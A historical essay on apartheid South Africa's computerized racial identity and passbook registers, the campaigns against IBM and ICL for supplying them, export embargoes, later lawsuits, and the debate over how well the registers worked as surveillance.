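# Apartheid South Africa's computerized identity registers as a precedent for AI-enabled state control

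## How South Africa registered people by race and computerized the records

Apartheid was the system of white rule and enforced racial separation that the National Party built in South Africa after it won the 1948 election. An official deciding whether a woman could live on a certain street first had to know her official race, so from the early 1950s the state compiled central registers recording the race of every adult in the country. From 1966 it moved these registers onto computers from IBM and the British firm ICL.

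Historians of technology Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht examined South Africa's computers alongside its nuclear program in *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* (2010). They use "technopolitics" to mean pursuing political aims through the design and use of technical systems. Their article does not discuss artificial intelligence, but later writers connected the registers to it. Whether that connection holds depends a good deal on what the registers were, who filled them in and what the government wanted from them.

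### What the law required

The Parliament of South Africa's *Population Registration Act, 1950* required a population register that recorded each person's race, and an identity card for everyone in it. Earlier laws had defined racial groups inconsistently. Posel (2001), in *What's in a name?*, explains that the same person could count as "coloured", the official word for people of mixed descent, when looking for work, and as "native", the official word for black South Africans, when marrying under customary law. People whose classification was ambiguous took advantage of this. Some fair-skinned children of coloured parents passed for white, sometimes only at work, and a 1936 law even let well-educated black South Africans petition for promotion to coloured. On paper, the new Act ended such movement by having one official judgment fix a person's race for every part of life.

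A person's race entry in the population register mattered mainly because other laws relied on it. The Group Areas Act of 1950 divided residential areas by race, and other laws segregated schools, work and public facilities and barred marriage and sex across racial lines. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems and their consequences, Bowker and Star (1999) cite a count of more than 11,500 convictions for interracial sex between 1950 and 1980.

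These laws could assign the same child to different races. Under the Group Areas Act, a minor took the father's race so that the family could live together. Under the Population Registration Act, the child of a mixed couple generally took the race of whichever parent had fewer privileges. Bowker and Star repeat a contemporary's example: the child of an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian district, receive an identity card at sixteen, and then have to leave home.

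Black South Africans bore the heaviest consequences, because their classification brought them under influx control, the laws that limited where they could live and work. *Biometric State* (Breckenridge, 2014), a history of fingerprint registration in South Africa, describes how these laws worked. Someone from the countryside needed permission from a magistrate or Native Commissioner to travel to a town, and then permission from the town's labour bureau to work there. Employers could not lawfully offer a job to anyone without the bureau's permission. A black person could spend at most seventy-two hours in a white area without special permission. Black South Africans had to carry a passbook, which they called the Dompas, or stupid pass, and any policeman could ask to see the permissions recorded in it. After 1958, women also had to report to the labour offices, according to Breckenridge's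 *From Hubris to Chaos* (2002), an early seminar version of the same research.

### How officials assigned race

The Act gave classifiers little guidance. The 1950 wording, as Posel quotes it, defined a white person as someone who looked white or was generally accepted as white, unless that person was generally accepted as coloured. A native was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an aboriginal African race or tribe. Everyone else was coloured, including Indians, though in practice the state treated Indians as a fourth group.

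Lawyers complained that nobody could apply such definitions consistently, but Posel thinks consistency was not the aim. The minister of the interior told parliament that race was a matter of social standing, which public opinion could judge, and the system's designers thought aiming for precision would waste money. Loose definitions let an official turn local prejudice into a legal fact without having to produce evidence.

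Her reading fits the way the government staffed the work. The first classifiers were the enumerators of the 1951 census, temporary white workers whom the government chose partly to reward party loyalty. From 1953 any official of the Department of Native Affairs could also classify people, and teams went to workplaces, stations and residential areas to do so. The classifiers made up their own tests. Some pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed there. Others felt earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones, and one man said that he could recognize a coloured person by the way he spat. A newspaper reported that officials in Johannesburg classified people who played soccer or had low beds as native, and people who played rugby or had high beds as coloured. Posel describes a magistrate who declared a fair-skinned woman coloured, apparently because she had converted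 to Islam, although people widely accepted her as white.

Anyone who objected had thirty days to appeal to a board, and could then appeal to the Supreme Court. The average wait was fourteen months, which left families in limbo because sending a child to a coloured school in the meantime could count as evidence that the child was coloured. Sources describe the number of challenges differently. Posel calls appeals remarkably rare, while Bowker and Star write that approximately 100,000 people applied for reclassification and that few succeeded. They can both be right, since 100,000 is under one percent of the roughly fourteen million people whom Breckenridge counts in the registers by 1967. But the proportion must have been much higher in the coloured population, which produced most of the borderline cases and numbered only about a million when the Act passed. A 1967 legal review quoted by Bowker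 and Star found ten reported court cases on the merits of a reclassification, and the court had sided with the board in only one. Ten reported cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that people who could afford to sue had a decent chance of winning and that most people could not afford it.

### From reputation to descent

*The Book of Life* (2014), a journal article by Breckenridge, traces how the basis of racial classification changed. In the early 1950s the test was "community acceptance". By the late 1960s it was descent, which officials established from their own files.

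National Party leaders had at first avoided defining race by ancestry because, as one member reminded parliament, few of those present could claim purely white descent. They relied on reputation instead, which left a loophole. Bowker and Star describe the case of David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents and lived in a white part of Durban. He received a white identity card after his white neighbors swore affidavits that they accepted him as white. Parliament responded in 1962 by excluding from the white group anyone who admitted to being of coloured or African descent.

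The larger change came in 1967. Sixteen-year-olds who had no classification from the 1951 census were starting to apply for identity cards, and the minister explained that they would now have to state how their parents had been classified. Under the amended Act, a child of two white parents was white, a child of one white parent and one coloured or African parent was coloured, and a child of two African parents was African. Another new clause said that if people had generally accepted a parent as white on the date of the parent's census form, that was conclusive proof of acceptance for all time. Together, these provisions meant that children inherited the classifications made in 1951.

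They also hid the process from the people being classified. To the register of whites, coloureds and Indians, clerks added about 100,000 people a year from birth records, mostly from hospitals, and assigned each a race. People learned which race they had been assigned when they applied for an identity card after turning sixteen. Breckenridge points out that the state had built most of this register by copying racial answers from the 1951 census onto punched cards, although the census forms promised that no government department would see those answers.

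The two standards conflicted in the case of Sandra Laing, who had white parents and grew up as a white child. In March 1966, when she was ten, her white boarding school expelled her for being coloured, and the state changed her classification to match. She could then lawfully live with her family only if she registered as their servant. Her parents appealed as far as the Supreme Court, and after two years she was legally white again. The timing suggests that the 1967 descent rule played a part, since it required a child of two white parents to be classified as white regardless of appearance. White parents still did not want her in school with their children. By 1983, Bowker and Star report, she was living with a black man and had applied to be reclassified again so that she could do so legally.

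### Two registers and two suppliers

The Act was meant to create one register for everybody, but the state kept two, in different departments and on different makes of computer. Edwards and Hecht describe the machines, and Breckenridge describes the offices that ran them.

| | Black population register | Book of Life register |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Black South Africans | White, coloured and Indian South Africans |
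| Department | Native Affairs (later Bantu Administration and Development), through the Bewysburo | Interior |
| Document | Passbook | Book of Life |
| Main contents | Identity, tax payments, movements, index to paper fingerprint files | Identity, race, address, marriage, driver's and firearms licences |
| Computer supplier | ICL | IBM |
| Computerized from | 1966 | About 1970 |

The Bewysburo, or bureau of proof, was the Pretoria office that kept black South Africans' records and fingerprints. A. J. Turton, a career official in Native Affairs, designed it in October 1950, two days after Hendrik Verwoerd, the chief architect of apartheid, took over the department. Black South Africans at the time had to complete and carry up to twenty-eight documents and forms. Turton proposed an identity card and a single booklet, which would list a worker's employers, tax payments, medical examinations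 and permissions to enter a town or look for work. A central bureau would hold the matching records and help police and tax officers trace people. He recommended this chiefly to save on clerks. He mentioned fingerprints only in the last paragraph of his plan, observing that without them a man could destroy an inconvenient booklet and apply for a clean one under a new number.

Parliament enacted the plan in 1952, in a law with "Abolition of Passes" in its title. The Bureau of Standards had already boiled, steamed and dissolved samples of laminated card to make sure that nobody could alter one. The first passbooks went out in March 1953, and by the end of October mobile teams had issued about 400,000 of them to industrial workers. A senior police officer explained that police who had a man's number or fingerprints would be able to use the fingerprint bureau to find out who he was and where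 to look for him. Each filing cabinet would hold cards for 60,000 people and have a clerk in charge of it. By 1966 the bureau held almost ten million sets of fingerprints and had a backlog dating from the 1950s.

That year it began moving its tax, movement and population records to magnetic tape. At first it sent punch cards to a data service run by International Computers and Tabulators (later ICL). In 1967 it acquired its own ICL computer. Converting the whole register took more than five years, and the fingerprints stayed on paper.

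IBM had failed to win that contract, but it won the one for the Book of Life, the identity book and register for everyone who was not black. Edwards and Hecht date this project to around 1970, as does Breckenridge. A notice from WISER, the Johannesburg research institute where Breckenridge works, dates the IBM-managed scheme from 1967 to 1983, which may include the preparations. The project had far more money than any earlier population registration. In the 1950s the Census Bureau had done most of the registration work in five military huts with worn-out tabulating machines. The Department of the Interior now built a thirty-story black tower in Pretoria, called Civitas, for 10 million rand, with an IBM computer room in the basement and more than 500 clerks and data processors in the central office.

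The government also planned to record more about each person. As the Act stood in April 1973, an entry could include education and occupation, marriage, vaccinations against polio and smallpox, passports, every departure from and return to the country, and licences to drive or own a gun. The identity number encoded sex, date of birth, citizenship and race. The Act also covered black South Africans, whose entries were to include an added line for "ethnic group or nation and tribe", but their records stayed with the Bewysburo. The Act denied an identity document to anyone who held a citizenship certificate from a homeland, one of the territories that the government assigned to black ethnic groups and used to strip people of South African citizenship.

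IBM South Africa's former managing director, Jack Clarke, told Edwards in 2004 that the idea for the Book of Life came from Sweden. Sweden had indexed its public records to a personal identity number since 1947 and computerized its civil registration in the 1960s, and Breckenridge accepts that the South African project followed the Swedish model. But Sweden kept its registers in about 300 separate municipalities, whereas South Africa put everything in one building. Edwards and Hecht add that Sweden never combined licences and certificates in a single book, and that Swedish numbers contained no digit for race. They think the comparison mainly helped South Africa pass for an ordinary Western state. The differences matter because apartheid needed a central file with a race in every number.

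Eben Dönges, the minister who introduced population registration, used the name "Book of Life" for the whole undertaking before the IBM project began. Breckenridge's article compares the two forms that registration took. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the state issued green identity cards that assigned official races to about six million people, based on the 1951 census. Breckenridge judges this effort surprisingly successful. The 50-page book that followed after 1970 failed even to re-register the people who already had green cards. One likely reason is that the book had to include documents from a whole lifetime, while the card required little from its holder.

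In 1984 the Bewysburo and its register moved to the Department of Home Affairs, where remote terminals let officials enter and retrieve records on the Pretoria mainframe. Two years later the government merged the two registers into one database. A new identity book, also green but with a bar code, replaced both the passbook and the Book of Life. Racial classification remained law under the *Population Registration Act, 1950* until 28 June 1991.

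## The case that computers were a pillar of apartheid

From the early 1970s, opponents of apartheid in the United States and Britain campaigned against the companies that sold computers to South Africa. They argued that the government needed records on millions of people to enforce its racial laws, and that it kept those records on imported computers it could not make itself. They concluded that the suppliers shared responsibility for racial rule and that a ban on further sales could do the government real harm.

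### A country that imported its computers

South African businessmen supplied some of the campaigners' best evidence. *Computing Apartheid* (Leonard, 1978), a briefing for American church investors, quotes the local head of the US computer firm Burroughs, who said in 1971 that without Western computers no bank could function and the government could not collect its money. In 1978 the head of computing at the mining group Anglo American described computers as a sector through which "a stranglehold can be applied on the whole economy".

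Figures in Edwards and Hecht suggest that the dependence was real, though businessmen sometimes had reasons to exaggerate it. They cite an executive who made a similar claim while asking the government to lower the sales tax on computers. In 1975 the Johannesburg magazine *Management* counted 1,119 computers in the country and guessed that the total was about 1,500. IBM had nearly half the market, the state was the largest user, and South Africa had almost no computer industry of its own. Computers were also large, delicate and expensive, which made shipments fairly easy to track.

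IBM soon lost its lead. The British Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Computerising Apartheid* (1978), a pamphlet based on confidential documents about ICL, lists 588 ICL systems out of an estimated 1,436 at the end of 1977, about 41 percent. The list excludes some classified machines. Five of the listed systems belonged to the offices that administered black South Africans and three to homeland governments. ICL installed the Transkei government's system in October 1976, the month South Africa declared that homeland independent and the United Nations asked every country to have no dealings with it.

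The best-known pamphlet was *Automating Apartheid* (1982), from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. Edwards and Hecht quote it as saying that the ICL network held details on 16 million black South Africans. *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains* (Conrad, 1982), an article drawn from the same research, adds that the Interior Department kept records on seven million white, coloured and Asian people on two IBM mainframes. The 16 million figure is doubtful. The Anti-Apartheid Movement had written of more than 10 million registration numbers four years earlier, and 16 million looks more like the entire black population, including children, than the number of adults with passbooks. Even 10 million records is far more than clerks could easily have managed on paper.

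Edwards and Hecht dispute how much control the computers gave the police, but the case against the suppliers did not depend entirely on that. The other racial laws relied on the registers even if the police could not search them quickly, so a company that built and maintained a register was helping to classify people by race.

Campaigners also argued that a supplier could not sell to South Africa's civilians without equipping its security forces. Under a 1970 law, Leonard explained, the government could order any company in the country to hand over goods it considered necessary for national security. Eight government agencies had already linked their computer departments so they could process each other's work. The Anglo American executive who talked of a stranglehold also said that government offices had spare computing capacity and that American officials could not stop them from sharing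 it with the police. Leonard concluded that a company's only real control was to refuse to do business with the country.

### What the companies answered

ICL defended its sales as a benefit to black South Africans. Its local managing director, John Starkey, told the *Financial Mail* in March 1978 that the boards administering black townships used ICL computers for jobs such as rates and rents, and that black people were "treated fairly as a result". Another computer stored information about black workers' skills, so that a skilled worker could be "easily traced" when an employer needed one. The Anti-Apartheid Movement replied that Starkey had described the computerization of influx control. He may have been right about the rents, but the same boards also ran the permit system, and workers did not necessarily benefit from being easy to trace.

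IBM's position was easier to defend. Its officials pointed out that the passbook system ran on another company's computers and that the IBM register did not cover the black population. Conrad answered that IBM's machines had a key role in the racial classification that made apartheid possible. He seems right, because a system that reserves land, schools and jobs for white people has to record who is white as well as who is not. IBM's register also covered coloured and Indian South Africans, so even on IBM's own account, its customers included an office that kept records on victims of apartheid. IBM had also bid for the passbook contract and lost, so it could hardly claim to have avoided that system on principle.

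The company also said that it could not police its customers. Its chairman, Frank Cary, told shareholders in April 1977 that IBM would not bid for business where it believed its products would "abridge human rights", but that no manufacturer could guarantee how buyers would use them. Leonard calls this a change of policy, because IBM had previously emphasized that it would sell wherever American law allowed. He adds that exporters had to certify to the US Commerce Department how a customer would use a computer, and that a company could always stop supplying parts. *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979), a legal article, cites a Commerce official who said that the rules for computers provided for inspections after a sale. Such inspections would have been difficult in South Africa, where a 1974 law made it a crime to answer business inquiries from abroad without government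 permission. This difficulty supports Cary's claim that IBM could not control its customers, but it was also a reason not to sell to them.

IBM's third defense concerned its treatment of its own staff. In a statement to Congress, IBM (1985) reported equal pay for equal work, unsegregated offices and housing loans for black employees. It employed 39 black people in South Africa in 1969 and 286 at the end of 1984, about 15 percent of its workforce there. Six of the 286 were managers. Edwards and Hecht, who interviewed former employees, think people should not dismiss this record too quickly. IBM refused to segregate its bathrooms when the law required it, and many of the black and coloured executives who later led South Africa's computer industry first trained there. But this record does not answer the objection to the register, because a company can treat its own employees fairly and still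 maintain a database that assigns a race to everyone else.

In the 1985 statement, IBM said that, to its knowledge, none of its equipment or staff helped to issue or monitor passbooks, and that it did not sell to the police, the military or the Department of Home Affairs. The statement did not mention the Book of Life. If WISER's closing date of 1983 is right, IBM had already stopped managing that scheme.

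### An embargo with two meanings

Campaigners wanted governments to stop the sales. In 1963 the United Nations had asked its members to stop selling arms to South Africa, but the request was not binding. In 1977 African states proposed much stronger sanctions, which the United States, Britain and France vetoed. Those three countries, Canada and West Germany then proposed a narrower text, which the Security Council adopted on November 4 as Resolution 418. It obliged every UN member to stop supplying South Africa with "arms and related matériel of all types".

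Nobody had settled whether a computer counted as "related matériel." Edwards and Hecht found a State Department cable that told American embassies in Africa to avoid interpreting the text because it could be read in several ways. The Carter administration decided that computers could count, and in February 1978 it banned the export of any goods, including computers, if the seller knew or had reason to know that the South African military or police would use them. Britain left computers out and treated even direct sales to the police as normal commerce. When campaigners complained about two ICL systems at Atlas Aircraft, which made military planes, a British minister replied that the computer was for general-purpose administrative use and was not part of a weapons system. The British government also owned 24.4 percent of ICL, so it had a financial interest in the narrower reading.

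In 1978, about 2,000 ICL employees in the United Kingdom went on strike over the company's sales to the South African police.

A more basic gap in the American ban was that it covered the military and the police, while civilian departments kept the population registers. Conrad writes that the overwhelming number of government departments were exempt. American firms could also supply South Africa from factories elsewhere. Conrad quotes an industry analyst's estimate that subsidiaries outside the United States made more than 70 percent of the American-brand computer equipment sold in South Africa. He also quotes an American diplomat who reported in 1979 that most US firms had kept up sales by switching to foreign components. In 1978 nine disk storage units from the American company Control Data reached the South African police inside a computer system that ICL had assembled in Britain.

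Critics of the ban reasonably called it unenforceable. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Exports to South Africa* (1982), a paper from a conservative think tank, argued that Washington could not track American parts through other countries' factories, and that Europe and Japan would sell South Africa whatever the United States withheld. ICL's sales in South Africa had jumped 68 percent in 1977, and Leonard thought that tighter American rules could be one reason. Heritage also wanted to reward South Africa for cooperating in talks on Namibia's independence, and argued that the United States had little leverage because it provided only 16.5 percent of South Africa's imports. But that figure covers all goods. Conrad puts American companies' share of computer sales at 75 percent in 1980, so an embargo that Britain had joined might have worked quite differently.

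President Reagan's administration loosened the rules on March 1, 1982. Edwards and Hecht give the year as 1983, but Crockett told the House of Representatives a week after the change that the new regulations had just taken effect (*Disapproval of New Trade Policy with South Africa*, 1982). Conrad also gives March 1, 1982, and *Administration Knowledge of Economic Costs of Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, dates the revision to 1981 and 1982. Edwards and Hecht describe a list of five "apartheid-enforcing agencies" to which companies could not sell computers, and they may have had a later amendment in mind.

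Under the 1982 rules, American companies could generally sell personal computers to the police and military if the machines did not contribute significantly to police or military work. An official told Conrad's magazine that the Commerce Department had no criteria for a significant contribution. Foreign manufacturers could sell the security forces systems with up to 20 percent American content, which would have covered many cases like the Control Data one. The department would look favorably on computer sales to most other government agencies unless the buyer would use the machines to enforce apartheid. That condition was more relevant to the registers than a ban on police sales was.

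### IBM sells its subsidiary

Meanwhile, investors had kept up the pressure on the companies. From 1972, minority shareholders proposed withdrawal from South Africa at every IBM annual meeting. Such proposals failed by wide margins, and a 1978 resolution asking Control Data to stop dealing with the South African government received only 4.5 percent of the vote. But each one made executives defend their South African business in public. Congress was also becoming interested.

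Amid growing unrest in South Africa, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over Reagan's veto, and it became law on October 2, 1986 (Congressional Research Service, 1987). Section 304 of the Act (*Public Law 99-440*, 1986) is titled "Prohibition on computer exports to South Africa", but it applied to government bodies such as the police, the military and the agencies that enforced apartheid, and not to most private customers. Much of this was already policy. A White House memo in the Reagan Library about a sanctions bill and a possible executive order says the administration had restricted computer exports to apartheid-enforcing agencies "for several years". The Act made the restrictions harder to undo, because a president could not relax a statute as Reagan had relaxed the export rules in 1982.

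Later that month IBM announced that it would sell its South African subsidiary to local employees. Its chairman, John Akers, blamed the political and economic situation and said that IBM was acting "before our freedom of action is further limited", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM to End Its Presence in S. Africa*. Jack Clarke, who ran the subsidiary, later told Edwards that senior management could no longer spare the time and energy needed to defend the business to Congress and the public. The financial stakes were small, since South Africa brought in less than one percent of IBM's revenue and sales there were falling. Most other American computer companies soon left as well, and Edwards and Hecht conclude that the movement's strategy had worked.

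Campaigners' pressure influenced IBM's management but did much less to stop the flow of computers to South Africa. While IBM was negotiating the sale of its South African business, Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that it planned to give the new company a renewable three-year contract to import and sell IBM products, a five-year contract for spare parts and service, and loans to help the buyers pay. The new owners, Information Services Management, took over on March 1, 1987, with exclusive rights to sell IBM equipment in the country. IBM opposed church groups and other shareholders who proposed ending those sales, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). IBM's departure left in place most of South Africa's dependence on foreign computers, which campaigners had identified as its weak point.

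### The argument in court

After apartheid ended, victims tried to turn the campaigners' argument into a legal claim. In 2002 the Khulumani Support Group, a South African survivors' organization, sued 23 multinational banks and companies in American courts. The defendants included IBM and Fujitsu, which had bought ICL. Edwards and Hecht note that the plaintiffs relied repeatedly, and sometimes exclusively, on activists' research from the 1970s and 1980s.

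They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring cases in US federal courts over certain violations of international law. The plaintiffs accused IBM of aiding and abetting, meaning that it had helped another party strip people of their citizenship. In 2009 a federal judge threw out the claims that the computer companies had taken part in torture and killings but allowed claims about the population registers to continue.

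The Supreme Court's ruling in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) then made such suits much harder. It required a claim under the statute to have a strong enough connection to the United States, and most of what the plaintiffs complained of had happened in South Africa. They rewrote their complaint to focus on what IBM had done in the United States. They cited its bid for the passbook contract and alleged that it had developed, in the United States, the hardware and software that the homeland of Bophuthatswana used to produce identity documents marking a person's loss of South African citizenship.

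The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, rejected both claims in *Balintulo v. Ford* (2015). The lost bid could not count as aiding and abetting, because IBM had not supplied anything. The claim about the identity documents was stronger, because the judges accepted that the statute could reach the design of such a system in the United States. But under the court's rule, a company was liable only if it had acted with the purpose of bringing about the violation, and knowing that its customer would commit one was not enough. The judges found no plausible allegation that IBM had developed its system in order to take away people's citizenship.

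Few sellers of computers would fail that test, because a company usually sells a database for the money, whatever its customer plans to do. A rule based on knowledge would have been much more dangerous to IBM, since the South African government openly announced its plans for the homelands. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in California, adopted such a rule in 2023. It allowed practitioners of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, to sue the American networking company Cisco, which they accused of helping to build a surveillance system that Chinese authorities used to find, detain and torture them.

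On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cisco v. Doe*, by six votes to three, that the Alien Tort Statute does not support any suits for aiding and abetting. Cisco argued that Congress should decide whether to extend liability from people who commit a wrong to those who help them. It cited a 1994 case in which the Court had refused to read aiding and abetting into a securities law that did not mention it. Defenders of such suits replied that international law had held accomplices responsible since at least the Nuremberg trials, and that an American attorney general had written in 1795 that people who aided an attack on a British colony could be sued under the statute. After *Cisco*, victims of apartheid could no longer bring the register claims under this statute, even with proof that IBM had intended the harm.

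These rulings leave much of the history unsettled. The Second Circuit decided only whether the complaint could go forward, so no trial established what IBM built for Bophuthatswana or what difference it made. *Cisco* is about what an American statute allows. Historians can also ask whether a supplier knew what its machines were for and whether it could have refused. The evidence against IBM is fairly strong on both questions. Campaigners had publicly criticized its South African business since 1971, and racial classification was the declared purpose of the law behind the register. Akers said in 1985 that IBM could leave the country with "very little financial sacrifice". ICL could even less plausibly claim ignorance, because its machines held the passbook records.

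The companies' best reply is that refusing would have changed little, since a competitor would have taken the contract, as ICL did when IBM lost its bid. That reply is weaker against a refusal by all the main suppliers, which the campaigners were asking for.

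## Edwards and Hecht's case that the registers failed as surveillance but served the regime

Edwards and Hecht argue that South Africa's black population register never delivered the central surveillance its designers had promised. They think the campaigners were largely mistaken to assume that the registers gave the police close control over black people's lives. The government benefited from the black population register anyway, because a large technical project made white minority rule look like ordinary modern administration. On Edwards and Hecht's account, a technopolitical project can succeed politically without meeting its technical goals.

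They take much of the register's early history from Breckenridge's *Verwoerd's Bureau of Proof* (2005), an article that he later revised for *Biometric State*.

### How the Bewysburo fell behind

A fingerprint can expose someone who already has a record under another name, but only if a clerk can find the earlier set, so trained staff had to classify every set by its patterns. In June 1952, before any passbooks had gone out, an official named L. J. Lemmer warned that nobody could reliably process more than thirty fingerprints a day. He estimated that the bureau would need 66 experts just to keep up with black South Africans turning sixteen. He did not estimate how many it would need for the 2.5 million men, and roughly as many women, who were already adults.

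The bureau could not find enough experts or keep the people it trained. Breckenridge reports that only twelve of the 96 trainees it hired in 1954 stayed. By March 1955 the bureau had collected more than 1.2 million sets of prints and classified 300,000 of them. Its director then put its capacity at about 300,000 sets a year. At that rate, classifying the almost ten million sets it held by 1966 would have taken more than thirty years.

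Clerks could look up the unclassified prints by identity number, but that helped only if a person gave the right number. People could therefore swap an inconvenient passbook for a clean one, as Turton had feared. In October 1955 the bureau's director admitted that some people had received as many as nine passbooks.

Passbooks were also easier to alter than the Bureau of Standards had believed. Police in Johannesburg arrested a man who had stripped the lamination from a stack of identity cards, erased the text and put in new details. A member of the bureau's fingerprint section then took a passbook apart by steaming it. People also replaced the pages that confined them to a farm or reserve, pasting in blank ones from other books.

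In April 1955 Verwoerd wrote to his department that the fingerprint project seemed "totally worthless", and two days later he told officials to keep issuing passbooks without waiting for it. By December the tax and movement records were nine months behind, so the bureau could not reliably tell the police where a man was working. A police captain said in 1959 that the bureau had been helpful at first but could no longer process all the queries. Police headquarters repeatedly told officers to stop sending them.

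Much of this evidence is fairly convincing because it comes from officials writing to one another in private, although some of them wanted more staff and so had a reason to stress the backlog. But it stops in the early 1960s, before the bureau had a computer. For later years Edwards and Hecht rely on the bureau's annual reports, which are less bleak. From the mid-1960s the bureau handled between one and two million sets of prints a year. It reported identifying 100,000 to 200,000 black people a year through fingerprint searches, and its technicians testified in one to two hundred court cases. In 1975 it still complained of a "critical shortage of manpower". These figures suggest that the bureau could often identify someone once the police had sent in a set of prints, but not that it could follow millions of people around the country.

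### What the passbook did without the register

Police could enforce the pass laws without Pretoria's help by checking the stamps in a passbook. Lemmer praised the new passbook in 1953 for sparing police a series of questions.

As the central records deteriorated, the government depended more on these checks. In September 1960 the official in charge of black affairs in Johannesburg complained that police were reluctant to ask for passbooks and that black people were "streaming to the cities". His department, with Verwoerd's support, called for tougher enforcement. By mid-1962 police were averaging 49,000 arrests a month under what they called Bantu Control Measures. Edwards and Hecht conclude that the passbook was useful chiefly as a pretext for random inspections and increasingly violent harassment.

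"Chiefly" may be too strong, because Breckenridge's own evidence shows that the passbook also worked well for tax collectors and employers. Workers had to pay overdue taxes before registering, and the bureau's director credited the system with an extra half-million pounds a year. On farms, a "Labour Tenant" stamp tied workers to their jobs until the employer agreed in writing to cancel it. In the cities, black women needed an employer's endorsement to stay, and many became domestic servants to get one. In 1959 Johannesburg's council reported no shortage of servants for the first time. Breckenridge writes that the system did exactly what its designers intended in this respect.

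So the failure was mainly in the central file. The passbook and the local labour bureau controlled people's lives fairly effectively, even though the state knew very little about them. Breckenridge called this "power without knowledge" in a conversation with Serlin (2017), in *Confronting African Histories of Technology*. He argued that biometrics allowed colonial governments to ignore the most basic facts about African people's health and reproduction. In 1942, for instance, doctors in the Transkei asked the government to register the births and deaths of black people there, as it already did for cattle. They did not succeed, but a decade later the same government department set out to fingerprint every black adult in the country.

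### Better machines and new states

Edwards and Hecht argue that once the government had committed itself to a technical system, it could see the system's problems only as inefficiency that better technology would cure. In the late 1950s officials proposed motorized filing cabinets, microfilm and punch-card machines, and in 1966 they turned to computers. Around 1979 the bureau and the state research council began to study whether computers could classify fingerprints, but the project apparently never got beyond research.

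The official reasons for collecting fingerprints changed in the meantime. In its 1977–78 report, the department said that fingerprints kept foreign black people from entering the country. A year later, it said that they were essential because so many black people could not be identified by name alone and did not stay long at one address. Treating the backlog as a technical problem also let officials discuss how to update the files while putting off the political question of whether anyone should need a permit to live in a city.

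Verwoerd may be an exception. In May 1959, as prime minister, he introduced a bill to turn the black reserves into self-governing homelands, which surprised even the former head of his department. Breckenridge suggests that he did so because his central register had failed, and that he chose to hand the problem of control to weakly supervised local governments. If so, the most powerful official involved had stopped expecting better machines to save the system. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is mostly timing. Historians often attribute the change to the British prime minister's "winds of change" speech and the police massacre of pass-law protesters at Sharpeville, but both came in 1960, after the bill. However, Breckenridge does not quote Verwoerd giving the register as his reason, and African colonies had begun to win independence before 1959.

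Edwards and Hecht's last argument is that computers also served the regime's image. By the mid-1970s, officials often cited them as a sign that South Africa was a modern country. In 1976 Connie Mulder, the minister of information, proposed a national information network and said that computers could make comprehensive data on each individual available for many purposes. He assured his audience that laws and departmental rules would prevent misuse. Mulder soon lost his political offices in a scandal over his misuse of public funds.

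Computers also helped the homelands look like countries. The South African government helped build their administrative offices, which typically included computer facilities, and encouraged them to keep their own population registers and issue their own identity documents. It could then present influx control as regulating travel between states. Breckenridge adds that the government built a handful of immigration posts at arbitrary points along thousands of kilometers of homeland border. Edwards and Hecht argue that the registers made it possible to treat stripping millions of people of their citizenship as recordkeeping.

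### What the activists got wrong

If the register worked this badly, some of the activists' descriptions of it must be wrong. Edwards and Hecht check several from *Automating Apartheid*, the 1982 Quaker pamphlet.

The computer in the government's ICL network held an index of names that told clerks where to look in the paper files. The fingerprints were kept in drawers that filled huge rooms until after apartheid ended, although the pamphlet said the network stored the prints of 16 million black South Africans. The mistake persists in a recent popular article, Voertaal's *Was the apartheid revolution computerised?*, which lists fingerprints among the electronic records of the Book of Life. The government did not decide to fingerprint the people in that register until 1981.

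The pamphlet also described an imaginary operator who prepared for a police raid by searching a computer for every black resident of Victoria Street, with pass numbers and fingerprints. The results appeared on a screen and went straight to the police. The fingerprints alone rule this out. On names and addresses, Edwards's interviewees said that computers mainly helped clerks to enter and correct records, and did little for enforcement. The department's own complaint that black people moved too often to be traced by address supports their account, since a list of a street's residents is only as accurate as the addresses in the register. A slower search could still have been useful to the police, and Edwards and Hecht accept that databases may have helped them draw up lists of people to follow or arrest.

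A third claim was that IBM had supplied software to the police. Activists cited an entry for a "Law Enforcement System" in a 1980 South African computer handbook. IBM denied that the product was for sale there and could not explain the entry. Conrad found this suspicious because a company representative had not denied it when he first asked. But an advertisement does not show that anyone bought the product. Edwards and Hecht point out that ICL had become the main supplier of police computers by then, and that software written for one manufacturer's mainframes rarely ran on another's. This is a good argument about the national police, but it does not cover local authorities, some of which used IBM machines. Nobody has shown that any of them bought the software either.

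Police did use computers effectively to find stolen vehicles. By 1978 they had 55 terminals around the country connected to an ICL computer in Pretoria, which held vehicle descriptions, licence numbers and engine numbers. According to an ICL memo from that year obtained by the Anti-Apartheid Movement, the system also handled salaries, personnel records and stores, and some border posts had terminals for checking car ownership. The Movement thought it inconceivable that the police would build such a network without letting the security police use it to catch opponents crossing the border.

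That guess was reasonable. According to a semi-official police history, the force had begun work in 1975 on a database that included everyone the police wanted. Edwards and Hecht write that activists exaggerated what police computers could do, but not what the police wanted them to do. It is unclear whether an officer at a border post could search the list of wanted people.

The police had other ways of finding activists. They used detention, torture, assassination and other forms of intimidation to build a large network of informers. They "turned" so many captured activists that they formed some of them into special units, called askaris, which assassinated former comrades. Police and government databases contained political information, but Edwards and Hecht think it unlikely that the databases played a vital role.

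### The missing police records

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. In 2004 Edwards interviewed about two dozen current and former executives and employees of the South African government and computer industry, but he and Hecht call these interviews "far from sufficient" to prove their point. People who had sold or run the systems also had an obvious reason to play down what the machines did for the police.

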